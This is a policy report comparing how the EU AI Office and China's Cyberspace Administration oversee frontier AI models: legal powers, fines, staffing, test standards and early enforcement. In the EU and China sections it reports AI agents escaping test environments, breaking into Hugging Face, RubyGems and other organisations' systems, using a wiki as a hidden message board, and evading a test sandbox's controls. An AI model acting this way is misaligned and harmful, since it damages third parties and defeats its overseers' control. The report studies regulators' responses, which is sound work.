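The two positions in the debate are easier to reconcile if one body tests models and another can block them. The institute could keep its informal relations with developers while a minister or separate regulator had the power to refuse a release, with published criteria and a right of appeal. Companies would still have some reason to be guarded, because they would know that the institute's findings might reach whoever held that power. Britain could keep a model off its own market but could not stop a launch elsewhere. The power would, however, give the government a way to respond if a company ignored the institute's advice.

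## The European Union's AI Office

Britain's institute has expert staff, a large budget and a direct route to the Prime Minister, but it cannot compel a developer to do anything. The European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff to use them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to act through the Office to demand a developer's documents, test its models, order a model off the market in 27 countries and impose fines that could run to billions of euros. The Office had 145 staff when those powers began, only 38 of them in its AI safety team. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but there was no public record of it testing a model, ordering a change or fining anybody.

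### Duties on developers and the Code of Practice

The European Commission set up the Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

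The Act places further duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it treats as a possible "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The American order of June 2026, by comparison, set its threshold by cyber abilities alone.

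These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, a year before they became enforceable. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more requests for information.

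The Code's eighth commitment deals with how a company organises itself. A developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the arrangements are sound. It must also give these people enough money, staff, computing power and information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist. Signatories also write a safety report on each of their most advanced models before release, but neither the Code nor the Act makes them wait for anyone to approve it.

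### From a request for documents to a recall

The Office prefers to begin with talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these do not settle its concerns, the Commission can use its formal powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the records that the Act obliges it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 91*, requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

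Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself when the documents leave questions open, or when the Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, raises an alert about a systemic risk (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can request access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the full access that the developer's own employees have. They can inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. On paper, this is much more access than Britain's institute gets by agreement.

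The measures that can follow an evaluation are in the European Commission's *Article 93*:

- The Commission can request that a developer meet its basic duties, such as documentation.
- It can request that the developer reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
- It can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

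Although these measures are called requests, a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The Commission can use the second measure to make a developer fix a particular danger only after somebody has evaluated the model, so the Office's staffing affects the Commission's legal powers as well as its practical capacity. The third measure has to meet only the general test of being "necessary and appropriate", but a recall is a drastic remedy for a weak safeguard.

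The Office can also hold a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct and the Commission makes no finding against them.

In urgent cases, the procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a first impression that the developer has broken the Act. It can do so even before opening formal proceedings. Of the Commission's powers, this is the closest to what the American government did to Anthropic in June, although the Commission would have to point to a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of a published law. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim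 measures, so a company would probably argue in court that a procedural regulation cannot create such a power. The regulation [took effect on 10 August], according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and the Commission has not yet publicly used the power.

### What the largest fine would be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $12 billion. In May, Christoph put the company's maximum at more than €9 billion.

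The fixed limit of €15 million matters for smaller developers because it exceeds the percentage limit when turnover is below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of that, a far larger share than Alphabet could be fined.

Press reports often give other figures. Some cite 7 per cent, which is the maximum fine for practices the Act bans outright, such as manipulative systems that cause harm, not for breaches of the rules on models. Christoph gives a limit of 1 per cent for ignoring a request for information or denying access to a model, but the Act as adopted in 2024 sets a single limit of 3 per cent for all of these failures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists them under the 3 per cent limit.

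Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the evidence and allow it at least 21 days to reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Anthropic had no comparable protections when the American government restricted Fable 5.

### How many people the Office has

Published totals for the Office's staff range from 125 to 165, partly because some of them include posts that nobody has filled.

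| Source and date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, autumn 2025 | More than 125 | People at work |
| Transformer, autumn 2025 | About 160 | The same people plus 35 whom the Office hoped to hire by the end of 2025 |
| Soares, July 2026 | 145 | People at work, according to a Commission official |
| Nair, August 2026 | About 165 | Apparently the 2025 count plus 40 advertised posts |

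The earlier figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The last comes from Nair (2026) in *The Enforcement Desk*, a weaker source that does not explain how it reached its figure. The official count of 145 is the best of the four. By that count, the Office was still about 15 people short of its 2025 target seven months after the deadline.

The 38 posts that some reports describe as an expansion in 2026 were only proposed, and Soares reported that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. They are probably the same posts as the roughly 40 that the Commission expects to become available during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). If the Office fills all 38 posts and loses nobody, it will have 183 staff.

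The Office also promotes the use of AI in Europe, and half of its current staff, 73 people, work in four teams that do not enforce the rules on models. The regulation and compliance team has 34 people, and the AI safety team, which examines how the most advanced models handle dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, has 38. Some members of the safety team may be lawyers or policy staff, so the Office could plausibly claim at most 38 frontier-model assessors of its own. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. Nair reports that the new posts are for legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technology specialists, so they will not all add to the Office's ability to test models.

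Hiring has been difficult from the start. Transformer found job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000 a year, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe has a very small pool of AI talent, and that many of the best people move to the United States or cities such as London and Paris. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two people left the Office for the British institute in 2025.

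The Office has still attracted some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But it was slow to fill its senior technical post, lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission didn't announce an appointment until the end of July 2026, three days before the enforcement powers began. It chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems. Transformer also found that the post of head of the safety unit was vacant in autumn 2025.

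The Office's budget is harder to determine. The usual figure of €46.5 million, which Transformer took from the Centre for Future Generations, was a set-up payment and is a poor guide to annual spending. At the advertised salaries, 145 people would cost between $8 million and $17 million a year, before overheads, computing and outside contracts.

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the Office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The whole Office once planned to employ 160 people. The compliance and safety units now have 72 people and would have about 110 with the new posts, about 50 short of Pour Demain's target.

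The Office may have to hire outsiders for much of the testing. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel. When choosing them, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it will count against many of the people who know frontier models best, because they learned by testing for the companies. Christoph thinks the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller than the Office's staff.

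### Who decides on a fine, and the trade dispute

The Office is part of the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which also works to grow the European technology industry. Its political head is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The Act gives the Office the right to hold dialogues but gives the formal powers to the Commission, which therefore decides on fines. The Commission's members include the commissioner for trade, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, deals directly with the American president.

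This reporting line has advantages. An order signed by the Commission carries the EU's full political weight, and a developer cannot look for a friendlier national regulator, as companies have done under EU data protection law. But the Office has no formal independence from the politicians above it. Even if its staff established a clear breach, the commissioners could delay the case, reduce the fine or settle for promises because they feared American tariffs.

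The fear is realistic. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reported. Every developer the Commission is known to have questioned about the summer's hacking incidents is American. Fining Anthropic might be easier than fining OpenAI or Google, since the Trump administration has quarreled with Anthropic, but that would be a poor reason to target it.

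The Google case also shows that American threats do not always stop the Commission. It announced the fine despite months of criticism from Washington, though the sum was less than a tenth of the €9 billion that Alphabet could face under the AI Act. Trade pressure seems more likely to affect the timing and size of a penalty than to prevent one. The pressure may also have eased. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped the Democrats' victory in the November midterms would make a global agreement on AI easier to reach.

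### What the Office has done since August 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | The Commission is in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped from tests |
| 24 August | The Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about a wiki its agents used |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman publicly mentions recalling models |
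| Early October | The Commission sends formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | It sends both companies a second set of questions |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both are in preparation |

The August requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to MLex. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions covered how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Other questions concerned copyright, because many developers had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none.

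The Office did not start with the companies that had caused the most alarm. Virkkunen explained that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. These probably included OpenAI and Anthropic, since each had received only two requests by late November, one in October and one in November. So the Commission relied on informal dialogue longest with the companies that had the most capable models.

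Events over the summer made that approach hard to sustain. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic then reported that a model had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, told reporters that there had been "many losses of control recently" (AFP, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). A few days later he said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

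Researchers also revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software package library, in May. The Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the attack. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not say clearly how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may have had a defence. Still, the Office learned of the attack about four months late, even though OpenAI is one of the world's most closely watched companies.

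The Office made the October requests because it judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had answered by 24 November, according to the Taiwanese report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), but Regnier would not disclose the number of incidents.

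Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Office has also invited experts, through the European Commission's *Call for participants*, to a workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer. The workshop looks like preparation for a first evaluation under Article 92.

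### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The likely case against OpenAI and Anthropic has a legal weakness, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke out. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to such activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official pointed out that Hugging Face has European customers.

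The text of the Act gives the Commission a better argument. Article 55 obliges developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. A company that already sells such models in Europe therefore has duties about how it develops them. Bloomberg's sources described a similar approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, though its drafters were presumably thinking of planned trials, not escapes.

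If the companies' reading prevails, the Office will have no power over a model while its developers are still finding out what it can do, which may be when an escape is most likely. The draft American SAFE AI Act addresses this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

### The first year of the Digital Services Act

The Commission has enforced a similar law before. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and it too lets the Commission demand information, order interim measures, accept binding commitments and impose fines.

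| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement began | Late August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal requests | October 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025, €120 million, on X | None |

The AI Office sent its first questions three weeks after its powers took effect, compared with about seven weeks under the DSA. If it opens proceedings in December or January, it will have taken four or five months, against a little under four under the DSA. The pace would be about the same, even though the Office has fewer people and no experience of enforcement. But it had an advantage, because the duties on developers had already applied for a year and its staff had spent that time talking to the companies.

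In the DSA's first year, the Commission also opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but it fined no one. The first fine came two years after the first case opened. A similar timetable for AI would put the first fine around the end of 2028, long after the models involved had become obsolete. A fine that late could still deter companies, but to act on the model that caused the problem, the Commission would need to use Article 93 or interim measures.

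The DSA offers an encouraging example of the faster tools. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about a scheme in TikTok Lite that rewarded users for watching videos, and said it intended to suspend it. TikTok suspended the scheme itself within two days, so the Commission never had to issue the order. In August the Commission made binding TikTok's promise not to bring the scheme back.

### Releases in Europe

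There is no public record of the AI Act's safety rules delaying, changing or stopping the European release of a frontier model, so the Office rates a 0 so far on the scale of recorded influence.

The clearest delay in European access had a different cause. Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model everywhere, and the Commission had no power to demand access until August 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave access to Britain's institute but to no EU body. By mid-May it had met Commission officials four or five times without offering the model, while OpenAI had volunteered access to its newest one, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for Mythos. Anthropic then decided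 to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its programme for cyber defenders, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). By September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Europeans also lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June, but the cause was the American export order. The Commission has declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU, so a change to a European version could have gone unnoticed.

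Older European laws have had more effect. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023. In 2024 Meta withheld models that process images from the EU in a dispute over personal data, and Apple postponed its AI features there, blaming the Digital Markets Act. These cases concerned privacy and competition, and they all happened before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, though companies sometimes cite them as proof that European AI rules keep products out of Europe.

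### Whether unused powers change what companies do

Some evidence suggests that the Office's powers influence developers even when the Commission doesn't use them. The leading American developers, other than Meta, signed at least part of the Code a year before anyone could fine them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet European law, and filed an incident report about the wiki within days of its public admission, or possibly sooner. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Transformer that frontier developers were interested in using the Code as a baseline worldwide. Christoph describes a similar effect under the DSA, where platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

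Sceptics can point to the same companies. OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems attack, the Office found the volunteered documents insufficient, and many developers ignored informal questions about copyright. In November a group of organisations including Pour Demain and The Future Society wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about, for example, evaluation results. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

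Both views are partly right, because the Office's powers need very different amounts of staff. Requesting documents takes the Office little work, since the company does most of it and risks a fine if it lies. A small office with a strong law can achieve a lot this way, and the AI Office has got answers from OpenAI and Anthropic that they had not disclosed voluntarily. But deciding whether a safeguard works, or whether a model is too dangerous to sell, takes people who can test it and defend their findings against the developer's experts. A company that doubts the Office can do this has little reason to change a release because of it.

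The AI Act is good evidence of commitment. In 2026 the EU's legislators postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but they left the powers over general-purpose models in place. However, the same amendments gave the Office more to do, including supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model, before the money for new staff had arrived.

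Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By her count, only about 35 people were working on enforcement, so she wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In August, the Office instead sent more than 30 companies questions, mostly about copyright.

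## China's pre-release registration of AI services

In China, a company must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before opening it to users. More than 860 services had completed the process by the end of April 2026, so the CAC has more routine control over releases than any American, British or European body. The European Commission, for example, can order a model off the market after release, but companies don't need its approval to launch a chatbot. China's registration tests mostly check whether a chatbot's answers are politically and socially acceptable. They hardly cover whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, or whether it could escape its operators' control.

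### How a company registers a chatbot

The system is based on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven government bodies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and development, as well as business tools that the public cannot use, so a laboratory can train a model of any ability and use it internally without registering it.

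The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, would have required a security assessment of every generative AI service open to the public. The final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning services that could influence what people think or bring them together to act. Chinese regulators had already used the phrase in rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022, and on synthetic media, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI law from the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Almost any general chatbot fits the description, because users can ask it about the news.

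A company with its own model first files its algorithm in an older register that the CAC set up for recommendation systems. It then tests the model against a national standard and writes a safety assessment report. Its application to the provincial cyberspace office includes this report, the user agreement, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents and tries out the model, then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the model again before adding the service to a public list. A company that only connects its app to a model already on the list registers with the provincial office alone.

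Companies register a service, but they replace the model behind it every few months. The national standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update but does not mention a new filing. The measures regulate services, so they probably do not apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights. This matters in China because leading companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot let anyone download their models.

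### What the tests measure

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose is to support filing and registration, so applicants have good reason to treat it as compulsory. Some of the companies it applies to helped write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

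An appendix to the standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, with a minimum for each type:

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age | 9 | 450 |
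| Commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Any of the above, as the company chooses | | 870 |

The first two groups make up three quarters of the questions the standard allocates. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for software to judge. In each test, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

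Another test measures how often the model refuses questions. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. Testers draw at least 300 of each, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it must answer include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

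The rules also bar companies from using a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Companies must filter the data they collect, and at least 96 per cent of a sample checked by hand must be acceptable.

The 31 risks do not include help with weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. A company could put questions about explosives under terrorism, or questions about malware under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require this. The pass mark would also be poorly suited to such dangers because it applies to the whole set of questions. Each political risk needs only 50 of the 2,000 questions, so a model could fail every question on one of them and lose about 2.5 points. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent in one answer out of ten has no useful safeguard, though insults at the same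 rate would be a nuisance. The test also does not require experts to spend days trying to defeat the safeguards, or to measure what the model can do without them, as the British institute does to find weaknesses.

The 2024 document on which the standard was based came closer. Its general provisions, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, required providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits the general provisions, including this passage. The removal may have changed little, since the passage had no test or pass mark attached, but regulators could have turned it into a test and did not.

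### Severe risks in the CAC's other documents

The CAC was aware of the omitted risks. An AI safety framework released under its guidance in September 2024 included the risk that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

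In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They are more specific than the frameworks but do not set a score that an agent must reach before release.

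Official worry about cyberattacks seems to focus on foreign models. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. But in August Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot, got around the controls of a British AI Security Institute test environment, The Straits Times reported. The American testing centre had already found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. These results show that a developer can satisfy Chinese regulators at home and still publish a model with weak protection against severe misuse. They do not show that the registered chatbots are equally weak, because foreign testers can download the models and examine them without the filters that a company may add to its Chinese service.

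### Approvals, delays and refusals

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them in that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Provincial offices had also registered 435 apps that use a filed model. Another 48 services and 46 apps followed in January and February 2026, according to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The same series lists 72 more services and 49 more apps for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 apps. At the March and April rate, the number of services would have passed 1,000 around the end of August.

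The work is unevenly spread. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (January 2026) put the capital's share of all registered models at 30 per cent. The title suggests that cities compete to have many registered models, which may make provincial offices less strict, since each rejection lowers their own city's total. The national review is partly a check on this, but with more than 400 filings a year, neither level can spend weeks on each model.

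The CAC publishes the services it approves but not the ones it refuses. The clearest delay is that of Ernie Bot, which the search company Baidu unveiled for invited users in March 2023 and opened to everyone on 31 August, after it had official approval. This rates a 2 on the scale of recorded influence, the same as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6, although Baidu may also have wanted time to improve the product. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed the first review for reasons that were not very clear, and had passed on the second attempt after a process that took months.

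A grade of 3 is harder to establish, because no public record names a frontier model that the CAC permanently refused. The authorities do remove smaller products in large numbers. During the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products and deleted over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). The actions against products probably ranged from warnings to removals, and there is no sign that any involved a leading model.

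Reasons unrelated to safety can also delay an approval. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the trade dispute with the United States had led the CAC to delay an application from Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China. If the report is right, the registration system served both safety and other purposes, as American export controls did a year later.

### The CAC's place in the Party

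The CAC is one organisation with two names. It regulates the internet for the government under its state name, and under its Party name it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping. The Merits & Tree digest uses the Party name for the 2026 campaign and the state name for new filings, but the same people are responsible for both.

An outsider can learn more from the CAC's rank than from its budget. The CAC supervises the whole Chinese internet, so its total spending would not show how much goes to AI. Provincial offices do the first review at their own expense, and companies pay for the tests. Above all, the CAC needs others to obey it, including ministries that want AI companies to grow. The American testing centre has no comparable rank. When the CAC objects to a model, it speaks for a commission that Xi chairs, and a company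 has no higher office it could realistically appeal to.

Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, signed the 2023 measures ahead of the head of the economic planning agency, four ministers and the head of the broadcasting regulator. The order indicates that the CAC led the work, but not that Zhuang outranked the others, most of whom also held ministerial rank. The CAC had issued the April draft alone, and the version that all seven agencies signed in July was narrower, so the other agencies may have won concessions. Even a regulator this close to the leadership probably had to bargain with the ministries responsible for industry and science.

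The same closeness helps to explain the content of the tests. Zhuang was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department when he signed the measures, and the CAC's main work has long been control of online speech. The CAC is not independent of the Party, formally or in practice, so its priorities are a fairly direct guide to the leadership's. Making companies wait for approval slows an industry that the government badly wants to succeed, so it must take the purpose of the tests seriously. The question bank suggests that this purpose is mostly political control and social order.

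### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a separate body with no power over releases. It appeared in February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the international network of institutes had left China out at its founding, and that the new body was meant to win China a place in such international discussions. The body's Chinese name uses the word for "network", which is more accurate than "association".

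AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Association as a coalition of existing organisations based at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Association uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and many of its leading staff hold posts there. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT both evaluate AI systems for risks. The Association seems not to publish a budget or headcount. Adding up its members' resources would greatly overstate its own, because those organisations spend most of their money on other work and answer to their own superiors.

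No statute created the Association, and the 2023 measures give it no part in registration. There is no public record of its findings reaching the CAC or of the CAC acting on them. The findings could reach the CAC through the Association's members. Tsinghua, for instance, helped draft the testing standard, which regulators issued two months after the Association appeared. But Tsinghua took part as a university, and the final standard covers none of the severe risks that interest the Association's researchers.

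In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) nevertheless called the Association's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. They expected its influence to depend on how it handled substantial obstacles at home and rising tension abroad. Part of the difficulty at home is that its respected scientists can persuade officials that a danger is real, but the power to act on it belongs to a regulator whose staff have spent their careers on other problems. The Association also cannot rely on companies' fear of stricter rules, as Western institutes may, because Chinese companies already face a strict regulator and have little reason to think that cooperating would earn them easier treatment.

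### The statements of November 2026

On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that co-signed the 2023 measures, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could reach development and internal use, which the 2023 measures do not cover. But the promise to speed up legislation was not new. The Merits & Tree digest records that the agency said in July it would speed up an AI law, and a senior diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August that research on broader legislation was accelerating. China's cabinet had already put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023.

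On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much more striking text, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. 青原 wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

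Sheehan's judgement is about the outlet as much as the words, since the CAC's frameworks had described similar dangers. Officials throughout the Party learn from a theory journal which ideas are acceptable, while mainly specialists read a technical framework. Eleven days later, the journal's website carried an abridged version, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). It repeated the warning word for word, so the editors evidently published the warning deliberately.

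There are good reasons for caution about the essay, however. jacquesthibs notes that some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also be read more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and poor countries' lack of computing power. 青原 called for red lines, early warning systems and AI that stays under human control, but also for room for industry to experiment. The proposals for cooperation start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and none involves slowing AI down. Two weeks later, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a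 side issue.

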